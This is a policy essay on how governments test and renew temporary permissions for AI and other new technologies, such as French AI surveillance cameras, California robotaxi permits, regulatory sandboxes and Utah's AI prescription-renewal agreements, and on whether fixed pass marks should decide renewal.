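President Trump signed the original telehealth law and three of its extensions, and President Biden signed the other three. Patients and doctors in every state use telehealth, and few people lobby against it, so a fixed test would add little protection against a change of government. Congress could, however, have used one to decide whether to keep paying for every kind of appointment or only for those where video works well. It has already treated mental health care separately. In December 2020, nine months into the pandemic, it permanently allowed Medicare patients to receive this care at home,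 provided they also saw someone in person. It has kept postponing that condition, most recently until January 2028, according to ASP RCM Solutions' *Medicare telehealth extension 2027*.

### France's camera trial

France went further than the United States did with telehealth by creating an independent body to evaluate its trial. A law of 19 May 2023, passed ahead of the Paris Olympics, let police and transport operators run AI software on live footage from security cameras and drones until 31 March 2025. They could do so only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events, and could not use facial recognition. The software looked for eight kinds of incident and alerted a person, who decided what to do. The need was plausible, since the national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

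The Comité d'évaluation's report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (January 2025), covers four users: SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP, the Paris police and the city of Cannes. How well the software worked depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Example from the trial | Committee's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| People or vehicles in a forbidden area | RATP: 1,222 correct alerts, 324 false | Broadly satisfactory |
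| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police: 21 alerts, none false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Dangerously dense crowds | RATP: 305 correct, 41 false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movements | Paris police: 2 alerts, none false | Uncertain |
| Abandoned objects | RATP: 42 correct, 151 false | Uneven |
| Firearms | Cannes: many false alerts, then some improvement | Uneven |
| Fires | Paris police: 7 alerts, 3 false | Very unsatisfactory |
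| A person on the ground after a fall | Paris police dropped it after early tests | Very unsatisfactory |

In Cannes, the software mistook a pavement for a person who had fallen over. It also mistook illuminated signs, and fountains at sunset, for fires. More seriously, it confused a homeless person with an abandoned object.

Correct alerts were often useless. At railway stations during the Olympics, the software correctly spotted 102 unattended objects, but 81 were things like cleaning equipment. During the Cannes film festival, it raised 37,194 alarms. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required anyone to go and look. Later trials in Cannes went better, after the city chose more suitable cameras and raised the threshold for an alarm. The Paris police had the best record. During the Paralympics, the control room acted on 55 of 431 alerts.

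The committee had more trouble counting the incidents the software missed, because somebody has to watch the same footage to find them. The committee asked several times for checks on a sample, but only some users did any, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to stage incidents, such as leaving a bag on a platform, to see whether an alert followed. The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, adds that the extra police on the streets during the Games limited what anyone could learn, since officers were already close to most incidents.

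The committee concluded that the software had limited but real practical value and that the trial had not violated civil liberties. It said that whether to abandon the trial, extend it or make it permanent was a political decision outside its remit.

### From one Olympics to the next

Politicians acted before hearing from the committee. Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, told members of parliament in September 2024 that he favoured keeping the technology, and Michel Barnier's government signalled the same in October. In early 2025, parliament added an extension to a bill on transport security, but the trial's legal basis expired on 31 March, before the bill became law. On 24 April, the Constitutional Council, which checks laws against the constitution, struck out the extension because it had no link, even indirect, to the original bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights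 group that opposes the cameras, cites the ruling in a later submission to the Council.

The permission lapsed for almost a year because of a point of parliamentary procedure, not because of the software's record with abandoned bags.

A law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics in France revived the trial until 31 December 2027, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. In committee, one speaker defended ending the trial before 2030 because an experiment is not meant to go on forever, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. The same speaker thought the 2024 timetable had been too short for a proper test.

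Within months, Nuñez, by then interior minister, included an extension to the end of 2030 in a broad public-order bill known as RIPOST. The lower house's committee deleted the extension by adopting *Amendement N° CL318*, in which Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues argued that the evaluations had shown the system to be ineffective. The government then proposed an amendment to restore it. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues tried to keep the 2027 date, saying that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked.

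The government prevailed. The final text, printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026*, extends the trial to 31 December 2030 and widens it from events to any public building or place that the interior minister lists as particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that each authorisation can now last three months and that officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The group fears this will make the cameras nearly permanent in practice.

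The evaluation probably helped to prevent the trial from being made permanent early. The Sénat found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and leaned towards an extension, partly because all four users had praised the technology. Opponents also won the committee vote with an argument drawn from the evaluation. But parliament still expanded the trial, and the 2026 text refers only to "predetermined events", without restricting the software to the tasks that had worked. The vote to extend the trial again came four months after the law that revived it, which was too soon to have learned much more.

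Nuñez had run one of the services testing the software and later became the minister responsible for extending it, but he does not explain all this on his own. Three interior ministers have held office since the trial began, and the ministry supported it throughout. A permission backed by a whole ministry can outlast any one politician. In such a case, a fixed test guards mainly against a poor system keeping the ministry's support indefinitely, and less against a good system losing its main supporter.

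### Trying a pass mark on the French results

Suppose the 2023 law had set a pass mark for each task of at least 75 per cent correct alerts. At RATP, the software would have passed on forbidden areas (79 per cent) and dense crowds (88 per cent) and failed on abandoned objects (22 per cent). That outcome looks sensible, and it is stricter than what parliament did. But at SNCF, only 660 of 893 alerts about forbidden areas (74 per cent) were correct over the whole trial, so the software would have failed on the railway at a task it passed on the metro.

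RATP judged only 11 of its 1,546 alerts about forbidden areas relevant, less than 1 per cent. If the law had counted only alerts that were useful in practice, almost any pass mark would have ended the trial there. An alert about a maintenance worker on the tracks can be correct but pointless, and each user decided for itself how to classify such alerts. A pass mark could therefore have changed the result completely or hardly at all, depending on a definition that most legislators would never have noticed.

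A rule based on correct alerts would also have been easy to game, because users could reduce false alarms by lowering the software's sensitivity. Some had already done this to spare their staff. RATP set the software to report only very fast crowd movements, and during the Olympics it reported none, so it raised no false alarms about them either. A fair test would therefore need a second pass mark for missed incidents, which the users mostly failed to measure. The easiest way to measure them would be the staged incidents that the committee had asked for. Staff could leave 100 bags on platforms over several months, on days that the vendor doesn't know, and anyone could count how many the software finds.

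If such a test had been written in 2023, the users would also have known that the permission depended on the missing figures. Because renewal didn't require any particular result, the police could skip the statistics without losing anything.

### California's driverless-car permits

California, unlike Congress and the French parliament, had to end a permission because something went wrong, and it did so without a pass mark. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for self-driving cars in three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

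For most of the scheme's history, a company did not need any particular safety record to move up a stage. To deploy its cars, it had to certify, among other things, that it had tested them and was satisfied that they were safe. The state collected data on "disengagements", when the software or a safety driver ended autonomous driving during a test, but companies counted these differently and no permit depended on them. The DMV could suspend a permit if it judged the cars "not safe for the public's operation", or if the company had misrepresented safety information.

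Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reached the final stage. On 10 August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had objected because it had logged dozens of incidents in which driverless cars got in its way. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation, and the company agreed.

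On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended with the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video, that poor internet connections had probably kept some regulators from seeing the end, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024, Cruise admitted sending a federal regulator a false report about the crash.

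The DMV received the full footage on 13 October and suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Waymo, which held the same permits, kept them.

### What a collision count would have missed

A pass mark would probably not have caught this. The natural metric for a driverless car is collisions per million miles, and Cruise had recently published a comparison in which its cars did better than human drivers. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the October crash would have raised its rate by about 0.2 collisions per million miles, a small change against a limit of, say, 30. The crash would also have counted as caused by a human driver.

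The crash mattered because it exposed a fault that could recur. The software misjudged the type of collision and so carried out a manoeuvre that could kill somebody trapped under the car. An engineer can see this at once from the video, but in a count of collisions, this crash and a scraped bumper each add one. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to change how they behave after a crash.

The withheld information is even harder to put into a metric. Nearly everything a regulator knows about a driverless fleet comes from the company that runs it. If the company is not candid about one crash, its other figures become doubtful too, including any used for a pass mark. An official can reach that conclusion in a day, but a formula would still use the company's numbers.

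This is the strongest case for discretion in any of these histories, but it specifically supports discretion to stop a service, as the DMV did. Two months earlier, the other agency had used its own judgement to expand the same company's service over the fire department's objections, and that decision looks much worse. A pass mark for obstructing emergency vehicles, measured from the fire department's records, might have delayed the expansion. It might not have prevented the crash, because Cruise already had cars on those streets.

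California has since added some numerical requirements. Under rules the DMV proposed in April 2025 and completed in 2026, a company must drive at least 50,000 test miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, at one stage before it can apply for the next. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and police can now send a company a formal notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. The DMV kept its general power to suspend permits and gained milder options, such as limiting a fleet's size or where it may drive.

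The mileage figures set a minimum amount of experience rather than a pass mark, since a company could drive 50,000 miles badly. That distance is also too short to show much about the worst outcomes. The United States has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is lower. The response time is closer to a true pass mark, because an outsider can time the calls and check whether they are answered within 30 seconds.

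After suspending Cruise's permits, the DMV gave the company a list of steps for getting them back but set no date, and it reserved the right to decide whether Cruise had completed the steps to its satisfaction. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, so nobody learned what the DMV would have accepted. A regulator could keep the power to suspend a company overnight and still publish, within a month or so, what the company must show before its cars return.

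## Regulatory sandboxes and the step to permanent law

California designed its driverless-car permits for one industry. Governments that want to relax rules for many kinds of AI product usually set up a regulatory sandbox instead, and some now want a quick route from a successful test to a permanent change in the law. The oldest sandboxes have run for a decade, so researchers can study their outcomes. The best-known research concerns how much money participating firms raised.

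### Funding after the UK's financial sandbox

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) received 146 applications for the first two cohorts of its sandbox and accepted 50. In 2017 it reported that at least 40 per cent of the firms that finished testing in the first cohort had attracted investment during or after their tests. This doesn't show that the sandbox helped them, because the FCA had selected firms from the applicants, and investors might have backed the ones it chose anyway.

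To address this problem, the economist Giulio Cornelli and three colleagues compared firms in the early cohorts with firms that entered later, since both groups had satisfied the FCA, in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024). They also compared participants with similar firms that never entered. Both methods gave similar results. Entering the sandbox raised the capital a firm obtained by about 15 per cent and its chance of raising any by about half, for example from 10 to 15 per cent. Participants were also more likely to survive and filed more patents. Neither comparison can fully rule out that firms chose to apply just when they were preparing to raise money.

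The British government used a much larger figure in its 2025 proposal for an AI Growth Lab. Citing an OECD report, DSIT predicted that participating companies would receive 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox. A gap that large probably reflects which firms get into sandboxes as well as the effect of taking part. DSIT also presented the FCA's record as evidence for sandboxes that modify statutes, but the FCA can waive only its own rules, not Acts of Parliament.

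A more basic criticism is that these studies measure innovation and not what happens to customers. A firm can raise £10 million, survive for five years and patent its software while selling people loans they can't afford. Hilary Allen, an American law professor, has argued that sandboxes tend to put innovation ahead of consumer protection. Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska warn of "riskwashing", where a regulator's involvement makes a risky product look safe. The funding results partly fit that worry. Cornelli and colleagues think funding rose in part because investors had less doubt about firms the regulator had examined, and customers may feel similarly reassured with less reason to be.

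The 15 per cent figure is fairly good evidence that a sandbox helps firms, but it would be of little use to officials deciding whether to make an exemption permanent. They would need to know how many of the sandbox firms' customers lost money, compared with customers of similar products outside the sandbox.

### Utah's legal-services sandbox

Utah tried to measure harm to customers directly. In nearly every American state, only lawyers may give legal advice or own a law firm. In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, opened a sandbox in which it could waive either rule for approved providers. A technology company could own a law firm, for example, and a legal charity could train domestic violence workers to help people apply for protective orders. The court mainly wanted to help the many people who go through a divorce, an eviction or a debt case without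 a lawyer.

The court's order set out principles that are unusually close to those of a fixed test. Regulators were to judge a provider's risk against the options people already had, which for many was no help. They were also to set thresholds for acceptable levels of harm. The order named three harms to look for:

- the client gets an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result
- the client fails to exercise a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice
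- the client buys a legal service that is unnecessary or inappropriate.

A new office within the court sorted providers by risk and required the riskier ones to report more. It regularly published how many services providers had delivered and how many complaints of harm it had received. Within two years, providers had delivered tens of thousands of services, and the office had counted only a handful of complaints of harm.

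That record is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because people often can't tell that legal advice was bad. Suppose the office received 10 complaints about 50,000 services. The rate of harm would be 0.02 per cent if every harmed client complained, but 2 per cent if only one in 100 did, and nobody could tell from the complaints alone which rate was right. Having lawyers review a random sample of files is a much better method. If they read 300 files and found no harmful advice, the true rate would very probably be below 1 per cent. They would also need to review a sample from ordinary law firms, since the court wanted to compare the sandbox with the legal help people could already get.

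The weakest part was the link between the measurements and the court's own decision. The default was sound, because the order ended the programme after two years unless the court expressly continued it. But the court had not specified what evidence would lead it to make the changes permanent. In spring 2021, less than a year after opening the sandbox, it extended the programme from two years to seven, with a new end date in August 2027. A longer trial can produce better evidence, but the court had little evidence when it decided to extend this one.

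### After Justice Himonas left the court

The programme's clear champion was Justice Deno Himonas, who led the reform with a former president of the state bar and promoted it around the country. He was on the court when it opened the sandbox and when it later extended it. He left in March 2022 to join a private law firm, and his departure was not prompted by any bad result from the sandbox. Utah is therefore one of the more informative cases for judging how far a temporary permission depends on one person.

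The court later moved the office that ran the sandbox into the Utah State Bar, the professional body for lawyers, who compete with the new providers. In 2024 the court tightened the conditions for taking part, requiring providers to show how they would reach people in Utah who lacked legal help. Researchers at Stanford Law School counted 39 authorised providers in 2022 and 11 in 2025.

Neighbouring Arizona's supreme court permanently repealed the ban on outside ownership of law firms from 2021, without a trial first. The same researchers found that the number of licensed firms there rose from 19 to 136 over roughly the same period. Investors may have preferred a state where the permission had no end date. But Ann Timmer, the justice who had led Arizona's reform, stayed on her court and became chief justice in 2024, so the two states differed in judicial leadership as well as in their rules.

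Himonas's departure only partly explains what happened in Utah. A second justice left the same year, and national opposition to outside ownership of law firms was growing. The court also had a reasonable ground for tightening the conditions, because a sandbox meant for people without lawyers does little good if it mostly gives investors access to profitable injury cases. The programme continued without him in a smaller form.

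The court's change of emphasis may matter more than who sat on it. The office had mainly measured harm, and on that measure the sandbox looked good. The court then narrowed the sandbox because of whom it reached, although it had set no standard for this in 2020. The SEC had also changed its criterion before it restored limits on short selling. The Utah court could have set two standards at the start: a rate of harmful advice no higher than at ordinary law firms, and a minimum share of clients who would otherwise have had no lawyer. Providers would then have known they needed to serve such clients, and new justices would have had a clear reason to keep the programme or end it.

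### South Korea's temporary permits

South Korea has made far more temporary permissions permanent than Utah has. Since January 2019, firms there have been able to request an exemption to test a product that a rule forbids, or a temporary permit if the law has no standard that fits the product. Either normally lasts up to two years, and the government can extend it once.

By early 2022, Korea's government had approved about 630 projects and counted about 130, or one in five, as having led to changed rules. Several projects can depend on the same rule, so ministries did not change 130 separate laws. The share could also still change, because many of the other permits were still running. Even so, Korea's record is impressive compared with the OECD's finding that sandboxes rarely lead directly to new regulation.

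Shared kitchens are a typical success. Korean food law allowed only one business to operate in a kitchen, to prevent contamination. In 2019 the government let a second business use the kitchens of motorway cafés at night, and later approved larger shared kitchens in cities. Parliament amended the law at the end of 2020. Inspectors already knew how to check kitchen hygiene, and the risk to any one customer was small and familiar. An AI system that diagnoses patients or refuses loans would be much harder to judge in 20 months.

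Korea also changed the default. Under later amendments, a firm can ask the responsible ministry to revise the rule, and if the ministry agrees that revision is needed, the firm can keep operating until the new law is ready. This prevents a good product from being withdrawn only because the legislature hasn't acted in time, which is how Medicare's telehealth rules lapsed during the shutdown. But there is no general pass mark for safety. The ministry decides whether the trial showed enough, and it may be the one that wrote the old rule and wants to keep it. Firms have complained that ministries attach so many conditions to a test, such as a cap on customers, that it can't produce convincing evidence. This would be harder if ministries had to state beforehand how many customers a test must include.

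### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz's bill, the SANDBOX Act, would create two-year AI waivers that firms could renew for up to ten years. The bill's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, contains detailed provisions on who judges the results.

A firm would apply to the director of the White House science office, who would pass the application to the agency responsible for the rule. The agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If it missed the deadline, the director would presume it had no objection. If it refused, the firm could appeal to the director. The director could also apply for a waiver on the government's own initiative. Kraus (2026) points out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the director could then decide the appeal if the agency refused. The director would have the final say on whether a risk was acceptable while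 pursuing the four purposes the bill gives the programme, which concern AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation.

Each firm would measure its own results and report to the director three times in each two-year term on its customers, any unexpected risks and harmful incidents, and the benefits of the waiver. It would also have to report any harmful incident within 72 hours and let the director inspect its records on request. These safeguards are useful, and customers would keep their right to sue. But nobody independent would have to check the reports, and firms could choose which benefits to count.

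The bill sets no pass mark for continuing. The director could revoke a waiver only if the firm broke its written agreement and failed to correct the breach, normally within 30 days. A firm that kept to its agreement while its product harmed people could therefore continue until the term ended, unless the agreement required it to stop.

The director's yearly message to Congress would list rules to repeal or amend because firms had been able to "operate safely" without them. The bill doesn't define this phrase, and a small trial can easily make a useful rule look unnecessary. If dropping a rule seriously harmed one customer in 10,000, a firm with 1,000 customers would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such harm during its waiver. Congress could then repeal the rule for 10 million people, about 1,000 of whom would be harmed. The list could also include any rule the director thinks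 Congress should repeal "for any reason", so a rule could reach the fast procedure even if no firm had tested operating without it.

Under that procedure, a committee would have ten legislative days to consider the proposal, the House would debate it for two hours, and senators could not use a filibuster, the delaying tactic that usually makes 60 votes necessary. Congress could approve all or part of the list, but members would have little time to ask how safety had been measured.

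Repealing a rule would also remove the safeguards that firms accept in the sandbox. To get a waiver, a firm must agree to specific steps to reduce the risks, but after repeal neither that firm nor its less careful rivals would need a waiver. The trial would have tested lifting the rule with safeguards in place, and Congress would then be lifting it permanently without them. Congress could avoid this by amending the rule to include the safeguards. Kraus notes that the bill allows amendment as well as repeal but doesn't encourage it, and suggests that this may be a mistake.

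PolicySoup's tracker, *S. 2750 (119th) Congressional Activities*, still listed the bill in committee in June 2026, with no hearings or amendments recorded. Opponents were still campaigning against it in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Cruz will have to reintroduce it.

### Waivers for one firm or reform for everyone

Supporters of the bill are right that some rules are outdated. Many transport regulations assume a human driver, which makes little sense for a vehicle without one. Kraus stresses that people are harmed when rules delay a useful product, such as an AI tool that helps stroke patients recover. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework* collects endorsements from technology trade groups and others, one of which values the flexibility a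 sandbox would give its members. These supporters think a waiver that has worked for two years should become law quickly, because each further year of delay repeats the harm.

The bill covers nearly any federal regulation, including those Congress ordered agencies to write, but not federal statutes or state laws, so it is narrower than some of its critics suggest.

Some supporters of deregulation dislike the method. National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) argues for better-designed sandboxes and for general reform over privileges for particular firms. Suppose two lenders compete, and only one has a waiver from a costly rule. The lender with the waiver can charge less even if its software is no better. It may also prefer the waiver to a general repeal, because repeal would give its rival the same advantage. It would then have good reason to seek renewals for ten years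 and little reason to produce evidence that could free other firms from the rule.

Waivers for single firms also make political favouritism easier. Goodwin argues in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that using deregulation to dispense political favours is prone to abuse. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* objects that the bill would create an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. A letter published by the WGA, the screenwriters' union, argues that ten years is far longer than anyone could need to pilot a product.

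A fixed test could partly answer each complaint. If a waiver ended after two years unless an independent evaluator found that the product had met a published pass mark, a director could do less to help a favoured firm. If a pass changed the rule for every firm that met the same conditions, the first firm would lose its privilege when the evidence came in. Some firms might then be less willing to go first, since they would pay for a trial that helped their rivals, but they would still have a two-year lead, which is worth a lot in AI.

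But some harms are hard to write into any test. Kraus reports that the US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refused an application, because some AI models are difficult to interpret. (Part of this requirement is in a statute, which the sandbox could not waive.) If a lender stopped giving reasons, its complaints might fall, since applicants would no longer discover that it had confused them with somebody else. A trial that counted complaints would show an improvement. The evaluator would have to check whether the information behind a random sample of refusals was correct.

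### Britain's AI Growth Lab

In October 2025, DSIT asked the public whether a successful pilot in its proposed AI Growth Lab would justify "streamlined powers for making changes permanent". Respondents could answer yes, no, maybe or don't know. Those who answered yes or maybe could suggest how to design these powers, but those who answered no got no follow-up. The call for evidence also asked about oversight, monitoring and which firms should be eligible. None of its 27 questions asked directly what would make a pilot successful, although the case for making changes permanent quickly depends on that.

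DSIT's examples show that it could have proposed metrics. One example is AI that interprets medical scans without a human. British regulations require a registered professional to take legal responsibility for each use of radiation and for interpreting the image. DSIT expects some AI models to match or surpass human accuracy and thinks the law should then allow automation. That condition is close to a pass mark, because the baseline is human radiologists and the main outcome is how many diseases the AI and the radiologists each miss.

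Such a pilot would have to be large. Suppose one scan in 100 shows a cancer and radiologists miss 10 per cent of them. After 10,000 scans, the pilot would include about 100 cancers, and the AI system's miss rate would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. After 100,000 scans, the uncertainty would fall to about 2 points. If ministers fixed only an end date, they might have to decide before the pilot had enough scans to distinguish a dangerous system from an excellent one.

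DSIT intended its "red lines", the rules that no pilot could ever relax, to include safety provisions, workers' protections and fundamental rights. But the radiation rules exist to protect patients, so a broad red line for safety would rule out the radiology example, one of DSIT's leading ones. In the House of Lords in March 2026, Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules that could never change, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the Lab would have safeguards built in. A workable red line would probably protect a level of safety and leave open whether a human has to provide it, but somebody would then have to measure that level.

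Responses to the call for evidence differed on how change should become permanent. BILETA (2026), an association of technology law scholars, wanted the Lab to turn its evidence into streamlined secondary legislation, which ministers draft and Parliament can approve or reject but usually can't amend. Responsible AI UK (2026), a research network that gathered its members' views, objected to bypassing Parliament. DSIT had promised to publish a summary of all the responses. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether DSIT planned to publish a response, the minister said the insights would inform further policy development (Parallel Parliament).

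The Lab that opened that month was much more modest than the proposal. According to the government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, the Lab advises firms developing legal AI, with help from the regulators of solicitors, conveyancers and data protection. Legal requirements stay the same and taking part doesn't count as approval, so there is no temporary permission to make permanent. The regulators hope to find unintended barriers in their own rules, and Howard Kennedy's *The UK's AI Growth Lab*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that firms which join early may influence how regulators interpret those rules. Those firms would then shape the permanent position without passing any test.

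### Permanent change without a new Act

The British government still plans a stronger version. The Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in the King's Speech of May 2026, would let ministers suspend laws for a sandbox trial and make successful changes permanent. In September, HM Treasury under John Healey promised that the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027. The plan has thus continued under a new chancellor, as Healey's predecessor, Rachel Reeves, held the post when DSIT first proposed the Lab.

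According to the guidance for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the government first identifies a law that blocks innovation and legislates for a sandbox. Approved businesses then agree on safeguards and test their products. After the evidence is collected and evaluated, the government decides whether to seek a permanent change. The guidance requires the approach to be "safe and effective" in one passage and "safe, effective, and beneficial" in another. It sets no numerical thresholds for these terms and doesn't name an independent evaluator. Officials can pause or stop a test if risks emerge.

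*The Regulating For Growth Bill* (Carr, 2026) argues for a fast route to changing the law. Carr, who spent three years developing proposals for a broader reform of regulators, hopes the bill will contain a very wide "Henry VIII power", which lets ministers change an Act of Parliament through secondary legislation. His best example is the electric scooter, which people still can't legally ride on public roads or pavements, years after the transport department proposed a bill to fix this. Parliament has too little time for every sensible change, so without a fast route a successful trial might never lead to permanent law. Carr also complains that a Lords committee's repeated criticism of an earlier bill on product rules left the final Act less flexible than it should have been.

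The objection to bypassing Parliament is still serious. A full Act lets members propose amendments and call witnesses, some of whom may speak for people the trial never counted. Secondary legislation offers fewer chances to do this. In the same announcement as the sandbox promise, the Treasury said that ministers no longer always need to hold public consultations. Regulators may also feel pressure. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that the bill would strengthen their duty to consider growth, though without undermining core objectives such as safety. A regulator that has that duty, helps run a pilot and then judges the results has an incentive to call the pilot a success.

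Parliament could accept a fast route to permanent law if it approved the test along with the sandbox, because it would then have made the main choice itself. Ministers will need legislation to open each sandbox anyway, and that legislation could contain the metric, the pass mark, the evaluator and the wording of the permanent change. Members would then debate how many missed cancers are acceptable before anyone had a result to defend. If the pilot passed, ministers could make that exact change through secondary legislation, but any other change would need a new Act.

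### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states. The deadline was 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed it to 2027, so there are few results to judge.

A firm and its national authority must agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. If the firm follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority may not fine it for breaking the AI Act during the test, but the firm must still pay for any damage it causes. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did and the lessons learned. The bodies that check AI products before sale must take this report "positively into account". The authority can stop a test if the firm can't reduce a serious risk.

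Of the three schemes, this one has the best measurer, because a public authority writes the report. But the report helps a product pass the ordinary rules without changing them. The AI Act doesn't require the plan to include a pass mark, although a firm and an authority could agree on one. The phrase "positively into account" is also one-sided, because an exit report may contain unfavourable findings, and an inspector should be free to consider those too.

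| Part of the test | SANDBOX Act (proposed) | UK sandbox powers (planned) | EU AI Act sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Chosen by the firm | Not fixed | Objectives and methods agreed in each plan |
| Pass mark | None | "Safe and effective", with no number | None required |
| Measurer | The firm | Not named | National authority |
| Date | Every two years | A time limit for each sandbox | Agreed in each plan |
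| Consequence | Fast vote in Congress, whatever the result | Ministers may seek a permanent change | Exit report helps with ordinary approval |
| Default | Renewal if the firm asks | Exemption ends | Ordinary rules apply |

The recommendation that EU member states agreed on in December covers sandboxes for all kinds of product. It isn't binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the European Commission's original proposal, from September 2026, as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The Brussels Times reports that the recommendation calls on states to define an "exit strategy" for putting a product on the market after testing, and encourages joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. That guidance would be a good place to recommend pass marks, since national authorities are only now writing their first plans.

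The US Congress would be harder to bind in this way. Lawmakers could amend the SANDBOX Act so that only rules with a certified pass got the fast vote, while the director's other suggestions went through the ordinary process. But the bill recognises that either chamber may change its own procedures at any time, so a determined majority could drop the condition, though it would have to do so openly and explain why a rule that had failed its test deserved a quick repeal.

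## AI prescribing in Utah under written pass marks

Some agreements in Utah's AI sandbox contain numerical pass marks, which most sandboxes lack. The company Doctronic has used an AI system to renew prescriptions in the state since January 2026. Legion Health, another company, has a 2026 agreement, with two written pass marks, to renew psychiatric prescriptions. Both companies need the temporary permission these agreements give, because Utah normally lets only licensed professionals renew prescriptions.

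The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy opened in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can waive a rule only if the head of the agency that enforces the rule also signs. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The Utah Legislature (2024) also provided for "joint interpretation agreements", in which officials only clarify how an existing rule applies to AI. Companies in the sandbox must still obey federal law, and patients can still sue them.

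### Doctronic's agreement

Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the licensing division signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on 23 and 24 October 2025 (the signed version kept the word "draft"). Under it, a patient first proves their identity and sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The roughly 190 drugs it may renew include treatments for asthma, high blood pressure and depression. The system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

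Supervision loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The agreement lists several metrics, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. Another metric is the share of requests that the AI approves, and it isn't clear whether a higher share would be better. A rise could mean that the system had become more useful, or that it was approving requests it should have refused.

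The agreement also leaves open what happens if results are poor. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office may ask for more reports and a plan to fix the problem. The agreement ends if the office decides the plan is inadequate. Either party can also end the agreement at any time for any reason.

### Legion's pass marks

Legion's system covers a much narrower set of drugs, such as common antidepressants. According to a summary from the Utah Department of Commerce, it must hand a patient to a human if it detects signs of suicidal thinking, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the AI's decisions must match theirs more than 98 per cent of the time. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the required agreement rate rises to more than 99 per cent. After that, they check a random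 sample each month.

More than 98 per cent of 250 means at least 246 agreements, so Legion can have at most four disagreements. More than 99 per cent of 1,000 allows at most nine disagreements. If each request is an independent draw, the chance of passing depends on the system's true agreement rate as follows.

| True agreement rate | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
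| 97% | 13% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

The test on 1,000 requests rejects weak systems much more reliably, but it happens after the prescriptions have gone out. A system with a true rate of 98 per cent has a 44 per cent chance of reaching that phase, where it would issue about 20 prescriptions that a physician would have questioned.

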